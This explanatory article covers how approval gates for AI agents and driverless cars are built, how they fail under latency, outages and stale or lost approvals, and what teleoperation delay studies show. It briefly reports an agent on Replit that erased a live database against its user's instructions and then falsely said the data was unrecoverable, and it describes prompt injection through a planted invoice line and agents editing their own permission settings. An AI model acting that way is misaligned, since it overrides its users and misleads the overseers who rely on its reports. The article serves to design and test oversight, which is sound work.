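# Remote authorization of autonomous actions under latency, outages and compromise

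## What does it mean for a machine to need permission from elsewhere?

Remote authorization requires an autonomous system to get permission from a person or service elsewhere before it takes a consequential action. The system decides for itself what to do next, but it is blocked from acting until approval arrives. A shop's card terminal works this way when it queries the customer's bank before accepting a purchase. Railways have long done something similar, with trains waiting at a red signal until a signaller, often many miles away, clears it. Developers now build the same arrangement into software agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps such as sending email or moving money. They also build it into driverless cars, which can refer an awkward traffic situation to staff in an operations centre.

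Remote authorization lets a machine do most of its work unattended while a person keeps the few decisions where a mistake would be serious. But it also makes the machine depend on a connection and on whoever is at the other end of it.

### The parts and the sequence

The *agent* is the software or machine that proposes an action and would carry it out. The *approver* is the person, group or service elsewhere that permits or refuses the action, and the *link* is the communication path between the two. The *gate* is the component that blocks the action until a valid permission exists. The gate enforces the approver's decision, and the two are usually in separate places.

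Suppose a company uses a software agent to handle its bills. The agent has matched a supplier's $5,000 invoice to an order and is ready to pay, but company policy requires a manager to approve payments of that size. The action is the transfer, the approver is the manager, and the link runs through the office network to the manager's phone. The gate is whatever blocks the transfer until the manager approves it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building such systems, lists sending money, deleting data and publishing content among the actions for which an agent must wait for explicit approval.

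Another example is a driverless car that reaches a junction where the traffic lights have lost power. Waymo (2026), which runs a driverless taxi service, told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars treat dark signals as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then crosses in turn. In some cases, the car asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and waits until they have dealt with the request. The action is crossing the junction, the approver is a member of the remote staff, and the link includes a mobile network. The gate must be on board, since nothing else at the junction could hold the car back.

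In both cases the sequence is request, decision, enforcement, effect. The *request* states what the agent would do. For the invoice, that means the payee, bank account, amount and date, because the manager can judge only what the request contains. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, gives the rule that an approval covers one exact effect and never a goal. If the manager approved "pay what we owe", the agent would choose the payees and amounts during execution, after the manager's review.

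A human does not have to make every *decision*. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions before they run, fixed rules return allow, deny or escalate, and the action cannot run unless the result is allow. The gate handles *enforcement* by comparing the permission with the action about to go out and releasing the action only if the two match. *ZeroGate* (2026), one design for a software gate, also marks each approval as used, so that the same approval cannot be used to pay an invoice twice. The *effect* is the change in the world, in this case money leaving an account.

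The payment that goes out can differ from what the manager decided. The manager can approve $5,000 and a gate that doesn't check the amount can release $50,000, or the manager can refuse and the agent can reach the bank by a route that bypasses the gate.

The manager's yes to one invoice also differs from the general instruction to handle the bills. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses "grant" for the general instruction, which delegates part of a user's authority under stated conditions. It uses "approval" only for an explicit confirmation that allows a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

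### Approval, stop commands, advice and teleoperation

"Human oversight" can mean several arrangements that behave very differently when the connection drops.

| Arrangement | What the distant person does | What the machine does if nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Permits or refuses a proposed action | Does not take the action |
| Stop command, or veto | Halts an action that is under way or about to start | Carries on |
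| Advice | Supplies information or a recommendation | Decides for itself |
| Teleoperation | Controls the machine's movements directly | Has nobody driving it |

A veto gives the manager as much control as prior approval only if the manager can respond in time. Suppose the agent tells the manager that it will send the $5,000 at five o'clock unless the manager objects. If the manager is on a flight and can't read the message, the money goes out anyway. If the agent needed prior approval, the flight would only delay the payment.

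Advice is harder to classify. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff answer specific requests from a car with advice that the driving system can use or reject, and that the service does not rely on remote drivers. Yet at the dark junction the car holds still until the staff respond, so their response acts as a gate. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because permission lifts a block without compelling the car to move. A car with permission to cross should still stay put if a cyclist appears. The exchange is advice if the car may cross after the staff refuse, and approval if it may not, whatever the operator calls it. *Remote assistance*, the usual term in the driverless-car industry, covers both advice and confirmation from a distant person to a machine that keeps control of its own movements.

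*Teleoperation* means that the distant person takes over those movements. Rules California adopted in 2026 legally distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. Under the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote assistant gives a vehicle information or advice in a situation it cannot manage, or alerts it that it needs to fall back to a stop. A remote driver performs part or all of the driving task in real time, including steering and braking.

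The distinction between guiding a car remotely and driving it is less clear than it sounds. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that a vehicle can be "in charge" of the driving while a human still performs some of it, and that the word "guidance" does not exclude this. The Californian text partly supports his objection, because its definition of the driving task includes planning manoeuvres as well as operating the wheel and pedals. A person who decides whether a car enters a junction at a given moment is at least close to planning a manoeuvre. The distinction still matters a good deal during delays and outages, because a car that steers itself can cope with a loss of contact that would leave a teleoperated car without a driver.

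### Where the gate stands

There are two ways to set up the invoice agent. In the first, the agent holds the key to the company's bank account, and its instructions tell it to check with the manager before making any large payment. In the second, only a separate service holds the key. The agent can submit a payment to that service, which uses the key after the manager approves.

In normal operation the two agents look the same, since both ask for permission and wait for it. But the first company has no gate, so its agent can pay without asking. It will do so if the model misreads its instructions, or if a supplier hides a line in the invoice stating that the payment is already approved. (Security researchers call the second case prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads.) An instruction to ask first, however firmly worded, works only as long as the model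 follows it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* draws the same distinction between the tools an agent can invoke and the actions it has authority to take.

Some designers move both the decision and the means of acting out of the agent's reach. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) has the model propose actions while an external control environment authorizes and executes them, and it forbids the agent from using another tool or agent to get around a denial. *aiAuthZ* (2026) runs the gateway on a separate machine from the agent. The agent can neither read nor change the policy that governs it, and a separate broker adds the secret credentials to a call only after the gateway has authorized it. These designs draw on older security practice. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in a post on AI agents that security professionals have warned against sharing credentials since passwords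 first appeared, and giving an agent the company's bank credentials is a form of sharing.

The agent must also be unable to weaken the permission requirement. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform on which coding agents help scientists run computations, lets its agents edit a user's project files freely but requires confirmation for writes elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because an agent with free access there could alter its own permission settings. For similar reasons, the agent must not decide which actions need approval. CyberScoop reports that joint guidance from US and allied cyber agencies gives that decision to the system's designers.

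The car fits this scheme less well than the bank key, which can be kept on another company's server. If the car's accelerator needed permission from a distant server, the car would stop whenever it lost its connection, as in a tunnel. Its gate therefore has to be on board, on hardware close to the software it restrains. Engineers can separate the two within the car, but they cannot put the gate out of the software's reach the way a payment service can.

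### Late answers, missing answers and bad answers

Even with a sound gate, the answer may be late, it may never come, or it may come and not deserve trust.

The first source of delay is *latency*, the time a message takes to cross the link. Latency figures are hard to interpret unless they state whether they cover one direction or the round trip. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds to its operations centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The round trip takes roughly twice as long, not counting the time a person needs to look at the camera picture and decide. For most approvals, the person takes far longer than the network.

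A late answer can also be a *stale approval*, a permission whose grounds have changed between the request and the action. The manager approves the invoice at nine, a colleague pays it by hand at ten, and at eleven the agent acts on the approval and pays it again. At the junction, an approval can go stale within seconds because the gap the remote assistant saw in the traffic has closed. In UT Austin's slides, each approval expires, after 15 minutes in their example, and the program rechecks the facts just before it acts. If anything has changed, the agent must stop and prepare a new request.

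If no answer has arrived, the network may be down, the approval service may have crashed, or the manager may be asleep or just slow to reply. The gate cannot distinguish between these cases, so designers set a time limit, after which the system treats a late answer as a missing one. They choose the limit to suit the action, because an hour's delay matters little for an invoice but is very long for a vehicle waiting in a junction.

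Some arrangements settle in advance part of what a machine may do if the link fails. A *lease* is a permission that expires unless the approver renews it, so it runs out even if the link is dead. *Revocation* is the withdrawal of a permission already given, and it works only if it reaches the machine.

Bad answers are a different problem because everything appears to work. The manager replies within a minute and the gate finds a valid permission, but the invoice is a forgery, or a thief has the manager's phone. Bad answers can also occur without an attacker, through *approval fatigue*, the tendency of people who face many requests to approve without checking. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes users who click "approve" reflexively. One common precaution is *k-of-n approval*, which requires consent from at least k of n approvers, such as two managers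 out of five. It helps only to the extent that the approvers can fail independently. If both managers rely on the same false summary of the invoice, the result is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats several supposedly independent safeguards.

Fixing one of these problems often worsens another. A second approver guards against a bad answer, but the payment must then wait for two people. A longer expiry time means fewer repeated requests to the manager, but it also gives the facts more time to change.

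### What silence should mean

A system *fails closed* if it treats missing permission as refusal, and *fails open* if it lets the action proceed when no answer arrives. Writers on computer security mostly regard failing open as a defect. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as falling back to a less secure state than others that were available, and traces it to a wish to keep things working and limit administration and support costs. UT Austin's slides more bluntly tell programmers never to treat an unavailable operator as implied permission. Failing open also helps attackers, because someone who wants a payment to go through only has to cut the link.

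Failing closed is clearly right for the $5,000 invoice. The supplier waits, and the manager can approve the payment tomorrow. A mistaken payment might be hard to reverse, while a mistaken refusal would lead to an apology or perhaps a late fee. The unpaid invoice is in a *safe state*, meaning the system can wait without the danger growing. Withholding a payment can eventually become harmful, as with an insurance premium due at midnight, but that point is usually days away.

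The car has no safe default. Failing open would send it across a junction that its software had flagged as too uncertain to cross without approval. Failing closed leaves it standing, and if it has already edged past the line, it blocks crossing traffic and any fire engine that needs the road. The danger may grow the longer it waits, so refusal does not put the car in a safe state.

The security term "fail-safe" hides this difference because it has two opposing meanings. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) records both. In one, the term is a synonym for "fail-secure": the system stays secure when something breaks, though the failure may still damage property or people. In the other, the system prevents that damage, though the failure may still let an intruder in. Blocking the invoice payment serves both aims, so the conflict is hardly noticeable there. Blocking the car's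 unapproved movement keeps the system secure but may endanger people or property.

In automated driving, the state a car should reach when a trip cannot or should not continue is called a *minimal risk condition*. Californian rules define it as a stable, stopped condition to which a person or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash. The definition does not require the car to stop out of a fire engine's way.

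The car therefore needs a *fallback*, which is behaviour agreed in advance for when the approver cannot be reached. The invoice agent's fallback can be as simple as leaving the payment in a queue and trying the manager again. The car's fallback may have to be a movement, such as turning out of the junction and stopping at the kerb. That movement carries its own risks, and somebody must approve it beforehand because nobody can do so once the link is down.

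## How is an approval gate built, and does the decision govern the action?

The $5,000 invoice can wait, so its gate has time for several checks between the agent's request and the transfer. The gate writes the payment in a fixed form, tests it against company policy and holds it if the policy requires the manager's decision. After the manager answers, the gate checks the conditions again, releases the payment once and records the effect. Software can lose or misapply the manager's decision, and recent tests of agent frameworks have found both failures.

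### Writing the payment down and testing it

An agent can request the same payment through a tool named "pay" or one named "transfer", and a rule that looks for one name will miss the other. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a software gate that first translates every request into a *canonical form*, a record with a fixed set of fields. For the invoice, these fields would include the actor (the agent, on the company's behalf), the target system (the bank), the operation (a transfer) and the parameters (payee, account, amount and invoice number). The translation drops the agent's explanation of why it wants to pay, so a persuasive argument can't affect the gate's decision. Text planted in the invoice could still have led the agent to fill in the wrong account.

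The gate then computes a *hash* of the record, a short string calculated from its contents. Changing the amount by even a cent changes the hash, so later steps can use it to confirm that they are handling the same payment.

The policy check takes as input the canonical action, the current policy and the state of the system, for example how much the agent has already spent this month. It returns *permit*, *deny* or *defer*. *Defer* suspends the action until something else arrives, such as the manager's decision. The same inputs must always produce the same result, so an auditor can rerun an old decision and see why the gate made it.

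The order of the rules matters too. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* puts deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends whatever remains to a person. The gate blocks a payment to a banned supplier, approves a $40 software subscription automatically, and sends the $5,000 invoice to the manager. If the allow rules came first, a rule permitting small payments could let through a small payment to the banned supplier.

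Fatmi's gate fails closed if it crashes, times out or cannot find its policy. In tests on a single workstation, all 200 simulated timeouts and shutdowns ended in denial or deferral, and the median decision took 2.2 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the manager's reply time. The bypass results are harder to interpret. Fatmi reports that none of tens of thousands of deliberate attempts to run an action without a valid permission succeeded, but also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993, which by the paper's own definition means that about 7 attempts in 10,000 ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program deliberately introduced.

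### Why one failed check should block the payment

Company policy will usually contain several checks. The gate might verify that the supplier is known, the bank account matches the one on file, and the invoice matches an order. Designers can combine the results into a weighted risk score or require every check to pass.

In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) argues that every mandatory check should have to pass before an agent may act. The paper proposes a *runtime assurance contract*, a set of rules that fixes what evidence the agent needs. The mandatory checks are *non-compensatory*, meaning that good results elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. Each check returns pass, fail or unknown, and unknown blocks the action as fail does. If the supplier database is offline and the gate can't compare the bank accounts, the payment waits, even if the invoice looks ordinary. A risk score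 can help decide which reviewer should see the payment, but it cannot release the money.

A gate that adds up weighted risk signals can miss a serious one that appears alone. In one software vendor's introductory example, which Zabolotnii uses as a test case, three risk signals have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system intervenes when the total reaches 0.6. Suppose the invoice gate used those numbers and gave the largest weight to a changed bank account. Even if the account had certainly changed, that signal alone would add only 0.45, and the payment would go through.

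Each alarm can block the payment on its own only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no signals that each sometimes fire alone, the score matches the all-must-pass rule in every case exactly when the threshold meets this condition. With a threshold that low, the score no longer trades one signal off against another.

Zabolotnii tested both rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes a change to a file, half of them with a planted fault. With the vendor's weights and threshold, the score let through 56 of the 63 changes that it should have blocked and all 24 that needed human review. The all-must-pass rule blocked all 63 but at first let through 7 of the 24. After Zabolotnii improved its detectors, it caught those 7 too, but the retest used the same cases that had exposed the gaps. The rule also refused 2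 of the 87 harmless changes.

For a second test, an AI model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gate. This time the all-must-pass rule let through 35 of 79 faulty changes, and so did a score with a suitably low threshold. Excluding test errors and faults that the detectors were never meant to catch, Zabolotnii still counts 16 misses out of 62. The all-must-pass rule couldn't catch these because no detector had fired. Likewise, if the company's gate never compares the supplier's account with the one on file, requiring every check to pass won't stop a payment to a thief's account.

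### Asking the manager

If the invoice passes its automatic checks and policy defers it to the manager, the gate stores the canonical record with its fingerprint and waits. In Fatmi's design, the manager's approval of this action is added to the system's state, and the gate then runs the whole policy check again rather than releasing the payment on the approval alone.

The second check can catch a stale approval. If a colleague has since paid the invoice by hand, the state shows it as paid, and the check denies the payment even though the manager approved it. This works only if the state is up to date. If the colleague used the bank's website and the accounts don't update until evening, the gate will pay the invoice a second time.

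Zabolotnii's contract also requires a fresh check after approval, and it cancels the approval if the rules, the context or the proposed action have changed since the manager saw them. If no qualified reviewer can answer in time, the contract postpones or stops the action and never approves it by default. In 18 scripted sequences, a simplified gate that kept old approvals after such changes gave the wrong answer in 5. Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected answers, so the result illustrates the fault but doesn't measure how common it is. In a later simulation with 72 attempted code changes, a separately written program with the same rules and stored information did as well as the contract. The benefit therefore seems to come from keeping and rechecking that information rather than from the contract's design.

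The request also has to reach the manager, who may be away from the office. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard, known as CIBA, for using a phone to approve an action that began on another device. Its examples include a customer at a bank counter and a shopper at a payment terminal. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* profile adapts CIBA to payments in which the payer is not using a browser on their own device.

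For the invoice, the exchange would run as follows:

1. The payment service sends a request to an identity provider, a service that can verify who the manager is.
2. The provider immediately returns a request number and its lifetime, which is 120 seconds in the specification's example.
3. The provider contacts the manager's phone, where the manager proves their identity and approves or refuses.
4. The payment service collects the result. It can ask repeatedly (*poll*), wait for a notice that the result is ready (*ping*) or receive the result directly (*push*).
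5. If the manager approved, the result includes an access token, a digital credential that the service can use to proceed. The service can't redeem the same request number again.

A service that polls receives different codes for pending, denied and expired requests, so it can tell a refusal from a missing answer. In ping and push modes, the provider does not have to report that a request has expired, so the payment service must track the expiry time itself.

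CIBA also has two optional safeguards that suit a shopper better than an unattended agent. A *binding message* is a short code that appears on both devices, so the shopper can confirm that the request on the phone belongs to the purchase at the till. The manager sees only the phone and has nothing to compare the code with. A *user code* is a secret that a person must supply before a request can appear on their phone, which stops strangers from sending unwanted prompts. The specification forbids the requesting service from storing this code, so an unattended agent could not start a request that needs one.

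The core CIBA specification has no field for a payee or an amount, though it allows extensions to add them. Without such an extension, the manager may prove their identity and agree to a broad category of access without approving the specific payment. A company that uses CIBA for invoices therefore has to show the payment details on the manager's phone and limit the token to that payment.

### Pausing and resuming the agent

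The manager may take hours to reply, and a computer may restart in the meantime, so agent frameworks save the agent's progress and resume it later. In *Guardrails and human review*, an OpenAI guide to its agent toolkit, a run that reaches a sensitive action records an interruption without taking the action, then returns the pending items and a saved state. The application marks each item as approved or rejected and resumes the same run from that state, days later if necessary. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

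Resuming can repeat work the agent did before it paused. In LangGraph, an agent framework from LangChain, the paused step restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If that step emailed the supplier before asking the manager, the supplier gets two emails. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a way to avoid this for model-written code. The system records the pending call and its arguments, then reruns the same code after approval, taking the results of finished calls from a log instead of repeating them.

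Waiting for approval can also introduce a fault. A Cloudflare sample program waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense, then processes it without checking whether an approval came back. A separate sample on timeouts does check, and stops with an error if the result is empty. If a timeout does return an empty result, as the timeout sample assumes, a developer who copied only the basic sample would have built a gate that fails open and pays the expense after a week without a response.

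### What an approval has to specify

A log entry is a poor substitute for a permission because, as Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits*, "Alice approved" does not identify what Alice approved or which policy was in force. In their design, an *adapter* holds the only credential for the external action. It compares a detailed approval record with the action about to run and refuses if the two differ. An approval in UT Austin's slides includes the exact action, an expiry time, the approver's verified identity and a random number that works only once.

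| What the approval specifies | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact payee, account and amount | The agent alters the payment after the manager approves it |
| Identity of the approver | An unauthorized person, or the agent itself, supplies the yes |
| Expiry time | The agent uses an approval long after the manager gave it |
| Single use | One approval releases the payment twice |
| Facts that must still hold, such as "invoice unpaid" | The approval goes stale before it expires |

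An approval gate needs to recheck the facts because they can change before the approval expires, for example if a colleague pays the invoice. It also needs an expiry time because nobody can list in advance every fact that the recheck should cover.

The manager may also want to correct the payment, for instance by reducing it to $4,800 because one item never arrived. An approval that covered only the original record would not match the corrected payment, so Bindschaedler and colleagues record fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result. The adapter then releases only the edited version.

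Designers disagree about what should happen if company policy changes while the manager is deciding. Bindschaedler and colleagues fix the policy version when the transaction begins and judge the payment by it, which gives auditors a stable record. Zabolotnii's contract cancels the approval and checks again under the current rules. Cancelling seems better for an invoice, because the company may have changed its policy in response to a fraud, and a second request takes the manager little time.

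Some frameworks let developers loosen these limits, partly to prevent approval fatigue. In OpenAI's toolkit, an approval normally covers one call, but a setting can extend it to later calls of the same tool for the rest of the run. With that setting on, the manager's approval of the $5,000 payment could also authorize a later $50,000 payment unless another check caught it.

A more cautious way to save effort is to reuse an earlier decision when the same case recurs. Bindschaedler and colleagues examined this with 271,035 recorded decisions on code changes, translations and writing suggestions. They counted cases as the same only if they matched exactly after irrelevant differences such as formatting were removed. Reuse would have avoided 0.9% of reviews for code changes, 16.8% for translations and 72.0% for writing suggestions. But for the writing suggestions that would have skipped review,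 the reused decision differed from the person's actual decision about 38% of the time.

They also tried a rule that let short, apparently low-risk translations skip review. The original reviewer had decided differently in about 63% of the additional cases it let through. A different decision isn't necessarily a better one, and some edits were matters of style. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a familiar case needs no review. For example, an invoice that looks identical to last month's may be a regular monthly bill or a duplicate.

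### Paying once and recording the effect

Suppose the gate sends the payment to the bank and the connection drops before the bank confirms it. The gate then has no record of whether the money moved. Sending the payment again may duplicate it, but without a retry it may never be made.

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that marks repeated attempts as the same request. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the approval record, so every retry carries the same key. A bank that recognizes it can return the first result without moving money again. If the bank ignores the key, the gate cannot guarantee a single payment, and someone has to check the account before retrying.

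Fatmi's gate also marks each fingerprint as used. When 64 parallel processes submitted a million copies of the same action in a test, the gate never executed the action twice. This method depends on what the fingerprint includes. If the record leaves out the invoice number, next month's $5,000 bill from the same supplier will have the same fingerprint, and the gate will block it as a duplicate.

The gate should then record what happened as well as what it decided. Fatmi's log contains only decisions, so it can show that the gate permitted the payment but not that the money left the account. UT Austin's slides call for a receipt with the identifiers the outside system returned and the effects observed there. For the invoice, these are the bank's reference number and the amount on the statement.

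The agent's own account is a weak substitute. UT Austin cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent on Replit, a coding platform, erased a live database even though its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The agent then told the user the data was unrecoverable, but a restore worked.

### Testing approvals and refusals in pairs

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether people's decisions determine what current agent software does. They set two requirements. *Refusal safety* means that a refused effect never occurs, and reversing it later does not undo the violation. *Authorization completeness* means that the agent finishes, within a set number of turns, every approved action that is still possible and whose conditions still hold. The unfinished work at any moment is everything the latest decision authorizes that the agent has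 not verifiably completed.

Either requirement is easy to meet on its own. A program that does nothing never violates a refusal, and one that executes every action completes all approved work. Both requirements matter for safety because an approved action may prevent harm. If the manager tells the agent to cancel a fraudulent payment and the agent fails to do so, the company loses the money, just as it would if the agent made a payment the manager had refused.

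Deng and colleagues first tested the AI models on 100 cases from a simulated online shop, with tasks such as cancelling orders and changing addresses. They ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a refusal. They scored the runs from the shop's records and disregarded the agent's description of what it had done.

| Model | Approved work completed | Refused effects that occurred |
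|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The models completed the approved work in 293 of 300 runs and never carried out a refused action. In one of the seven incomplete runs, the model cancelled one order and asked again about a second that the user had already approved. In another, it found a price difference and asked for confirmation, which was arguably right. In a further 3,300 runs with approvals only, some with reworded prompts, the models left 68 incomplete. The perfect record on refusals is encouraging, but it rests on only 100 runs per model, so each model's true failure rate on such cases could be as high as 3.7%, the upper end of the paper's 95% interval.

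### Decisions that the surrounding software loses

The larger failures were in the software that runs the models. Deng and colleagues tested version 1.15.37 of CrewAI, a framework for building agents and workflows, by pausing workflows for approval and then restoring them. CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. It had stored the approvals correctly, but it did not put the approved step back on its schedule if the workflow had paused where parallel branches meet or where the program chooses a route. CrewAI enforced all 672 refusals, and after the researchers repaired a copy of the code, it carried out all 672 approved actions.

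The test repeated 42 shop tasks under conditions chosen to expose this kind of fault, so the 50% failure rate does not mean that CrewAI users lose half their approved work. The failures show that saving a decision is not enough if the scheduler no longer treats the action as waiting.

Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals in a different way. Deng and colleagues tested it on three tasks that each called for two cancellations. The software carried out both cancellations when the approvals arrived one after the other or in separate parallel replies, but only one when a single reply carried both approvals. This happened in all three tasks with all three models, so the fault lay in how the framework handled the combined reply. A manager who approved two invoices together in such a system could see two approvals on the screen even though only one supplier had been paid.

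CrewAI and Google's kit left approved work undone, which delays a payment but doesn't send money against the manager's wishes. Deng and colleagues also found cases of the more dangerous error in n8n, a tool with which people assemble automated workflows from ready-made blocks. They selected 100 public workflows that appeared to include human approval, and 59 allowed a fair comparison between approving and rejecting. In 55 of these, a rejection stopped the action. In the other four it didn't:

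- One sent a reply to a customer.
- One put a video into production.
- One published a social media post.
- One followed its rejection path but still recorded the item's status as "Approved".

The first three workflows waited for a person's answer, then continued without checking whether it was yes or no. All four contained an approval step, so a reviewer who looked only for that step would have passed all four. Rejecting a test request and checking the resulting records would have exposed the fault.

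The 6.8% rate (four out of 59) shouldn't be generalized to all n8n workflows, because the researchers chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, and public examples may differ from those companies run privately. The shop cases were also chosen for their risk, so none of these figures estimates how often approvals fail in ordinary use. They do show that the faults exist and that others can reproduce them.

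### When the facts or the decision change

Deng and colleagues also tested stale approvals, using simulated bank transfers in the Agno framework. In one set of cases, a person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Before the agent resumed, another authorized payment went out, so the transfer would now break the condition. The agent made the transfer anyway in all four cases, with each of the three models.

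A fresh policy check of the kind Fatmi describes could have caught this if the policy included the condition and the gate had access to the current balance. If a manager states the condition only in a message, such as "pay this as long as we keep $20,000 in the account", the gate can't test it unless it can turn that sentence into a check.

In another set of cases, the person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one as the agent resumed. The agent made the original transfer before processing the new message, again in all four cases with each model. Agno had stored the original approval separately from the conversation, and the new message did not cancel it. The test used only a few cases, and the researchers had to adapt the procedure for two of the models. But the same thing could easily happen with the invoice. If the manager approves the payment and then writes "wait,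 don't pay that one", the system has to revoke the stored approval before it lets the agent continue.

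## How much delay can remote control and remote approval tolerate?

A gate can enforce the right decision too late to be useful. The tolerable delay depends mainly on what the remote person does. Someone steering a machine has to see the result of each movement before choosing the next, so a delay of even a few tenths of a second causes trouble. Someone approving an action that the machine carries out alone can take much longer, provided the machine can wait safely or recheck the facts before acting.

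### Moving and waiting

Engineers first studied the problem with manipulators, mechanical hands that let people work at a distance, for instance on radioactive material. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan ran the best-known early experiments at MIT in the 1960s. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (Korte, Nair and colleagues, 2014) describes one in which the operator moved a gripper in two dimensions and grasped a small block, with a delay of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. The operator's commands were delayed, but the view of the gripper was live. Each figure is therefore the whole time between moving a hand and seeing the result, so it is comparable to a round trip.

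Continuous steering works badly under such a delay. Suppose the gripper is two centimetres short of the block. The operator commands it forward two centimetres, sees no movement and repeats the command. Three seconds later the gripper overshoots the block, and the operator's correction also arrives late.

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made one movement without feedback, stopped until they could see where it had taken the gripper, and then made the next. Because they did this so consistently, Ferrell could predict how long a delayed task would take from trials without delay. A simplified version of the formula in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* is:

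*T* = *T*₀ + *N*(*r* + *d*) + *d*

Here *T*₀ is the time the task takes without delay, *N* is the number of separate movements, *r* is the operator's reaction time and *d* is the delay. The last *d* is the wait to see that the gripper has closed. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a five-movement task that takes 10 seconds without delay takes 17 seconds with a one-second delay and about 30 with a 3.2-second delay. Every movement adds another delay, so delicate tasks slow down the most.

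In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) confirmed this with a more capable manipulator and a delay of 3.5 seconds. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits, and final positioning took a larger share of that time than it did without delay.

### Letting the machine make the corrections

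The speed of light limits how much the delay can be shortened, so engineers also tried to reduce the number of waits. Black put the round trip between the Earth and the Moon, by relay satellite, at five to six seconds.

Their main answer was *supervisory control*, which Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* compares to a supervisor directing a subordinate. The person sends goals, constraints and plans to a computer at the remote site, which carries them out using its own sensors and reports back. If the gripper touches the block off centre, the computer can correct it at once, whereas a distant operator would need a full round trip to notice and fix the error.

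*A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) tested supervisory control with a simulated gripper that had to put a block into a hole. The operator could steer the gripper directly or use three built-in routines, which picked up the block, searched for the hole, and lowered and released the block. The routines reduced the perceptual burden on operators more than they shortened the task, and operators needed more training to use them. McCandlish also observed anecdotally that operators still wanted to watch while a routine ran, to reassure themselves that it was doing what they had intended.

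Supervisory control is close to remote approval, since in both a person decides what should happen and the machine handles the details. They differ in who makes the proposal: McCandlish's supervisor composed the instructions, while an approver answers an agent's request. But McCandlish also expected a good remote machine to request further instructions when it could not carry out the ones it had, much as a driverless car now does at a confusing junction.

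Another remedy leaves the person in direct control and improves the display. Sheridan describes displays that draw a stick figure of the robot arm over the delayed video. The figure responds immediately, so the operator can see where a movement should end and make several movements before stopping to check. This helps only if the computer's model is right, and the display can't show that an object has moved since the camera recorded the scene.

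### When steering becomes difficult

Later experiments used much shorter delays, closer to those of modern networks. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, 34 people performed four tasks with a surgical robot under delays of 0 to 300 milliseconds. They were measurably slower at 70 milliseconds than with no delay. They did no worse at 100 milliseconds than at 70, but beyond 100 their times rose with the delay.

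*Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, which combined surgical tasks with measurements of brain activity, identifies 150 milliseconds as the critical delay. Above that, operators noticed that their right hand was harder to control and adjusted their behaviour. At 200 and 300 milliseconds, many of them alternated between moving and waiting, as Ferrell's operators had done with delays about ten times as long.

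The threshold was somewhat higher for people driving a small mobile robot. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports that their speed and accuracy both first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Judging by the published statistics, the study had only about ten participants, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect at shorter delays.

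These numbers differ partly because people can trade speed for accuracy. Korte and colleagues had 12 men guide a robot arm through a course of eight gates, with up to 2.5 seconds of added delay. When the men set their own pace and the delays came in random order, they generally took longer as the delay grew, but their errors showed no clear trend. When they had to finish in 90 seconds, average error rose with the delay, although the differences were not statistically significant across the whole group. A remote driver in moving traffic has less freedom to slow down than a surgeon often has.

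Experience also affects how much delay operators can tolerate. In the study with 34 participants, people who had used surgical robots before performed at least as well with delays of up to 100 milliseconds as the less experienced groups did with no delay.

The most quoted figure for cars is 300 milliseconds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) cited it in letters to driverless-vehicle companies as a latency that can reduce driving performance. The figure comes from a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. In that study, 28 people drove in several scenarios, and latency harmed both their performance and their ratings of the experience. The office didn't specify in the letters whether the 300 milliseconds are one-way or round-trip, which matters when comparing the figure with a company's one-way latency.

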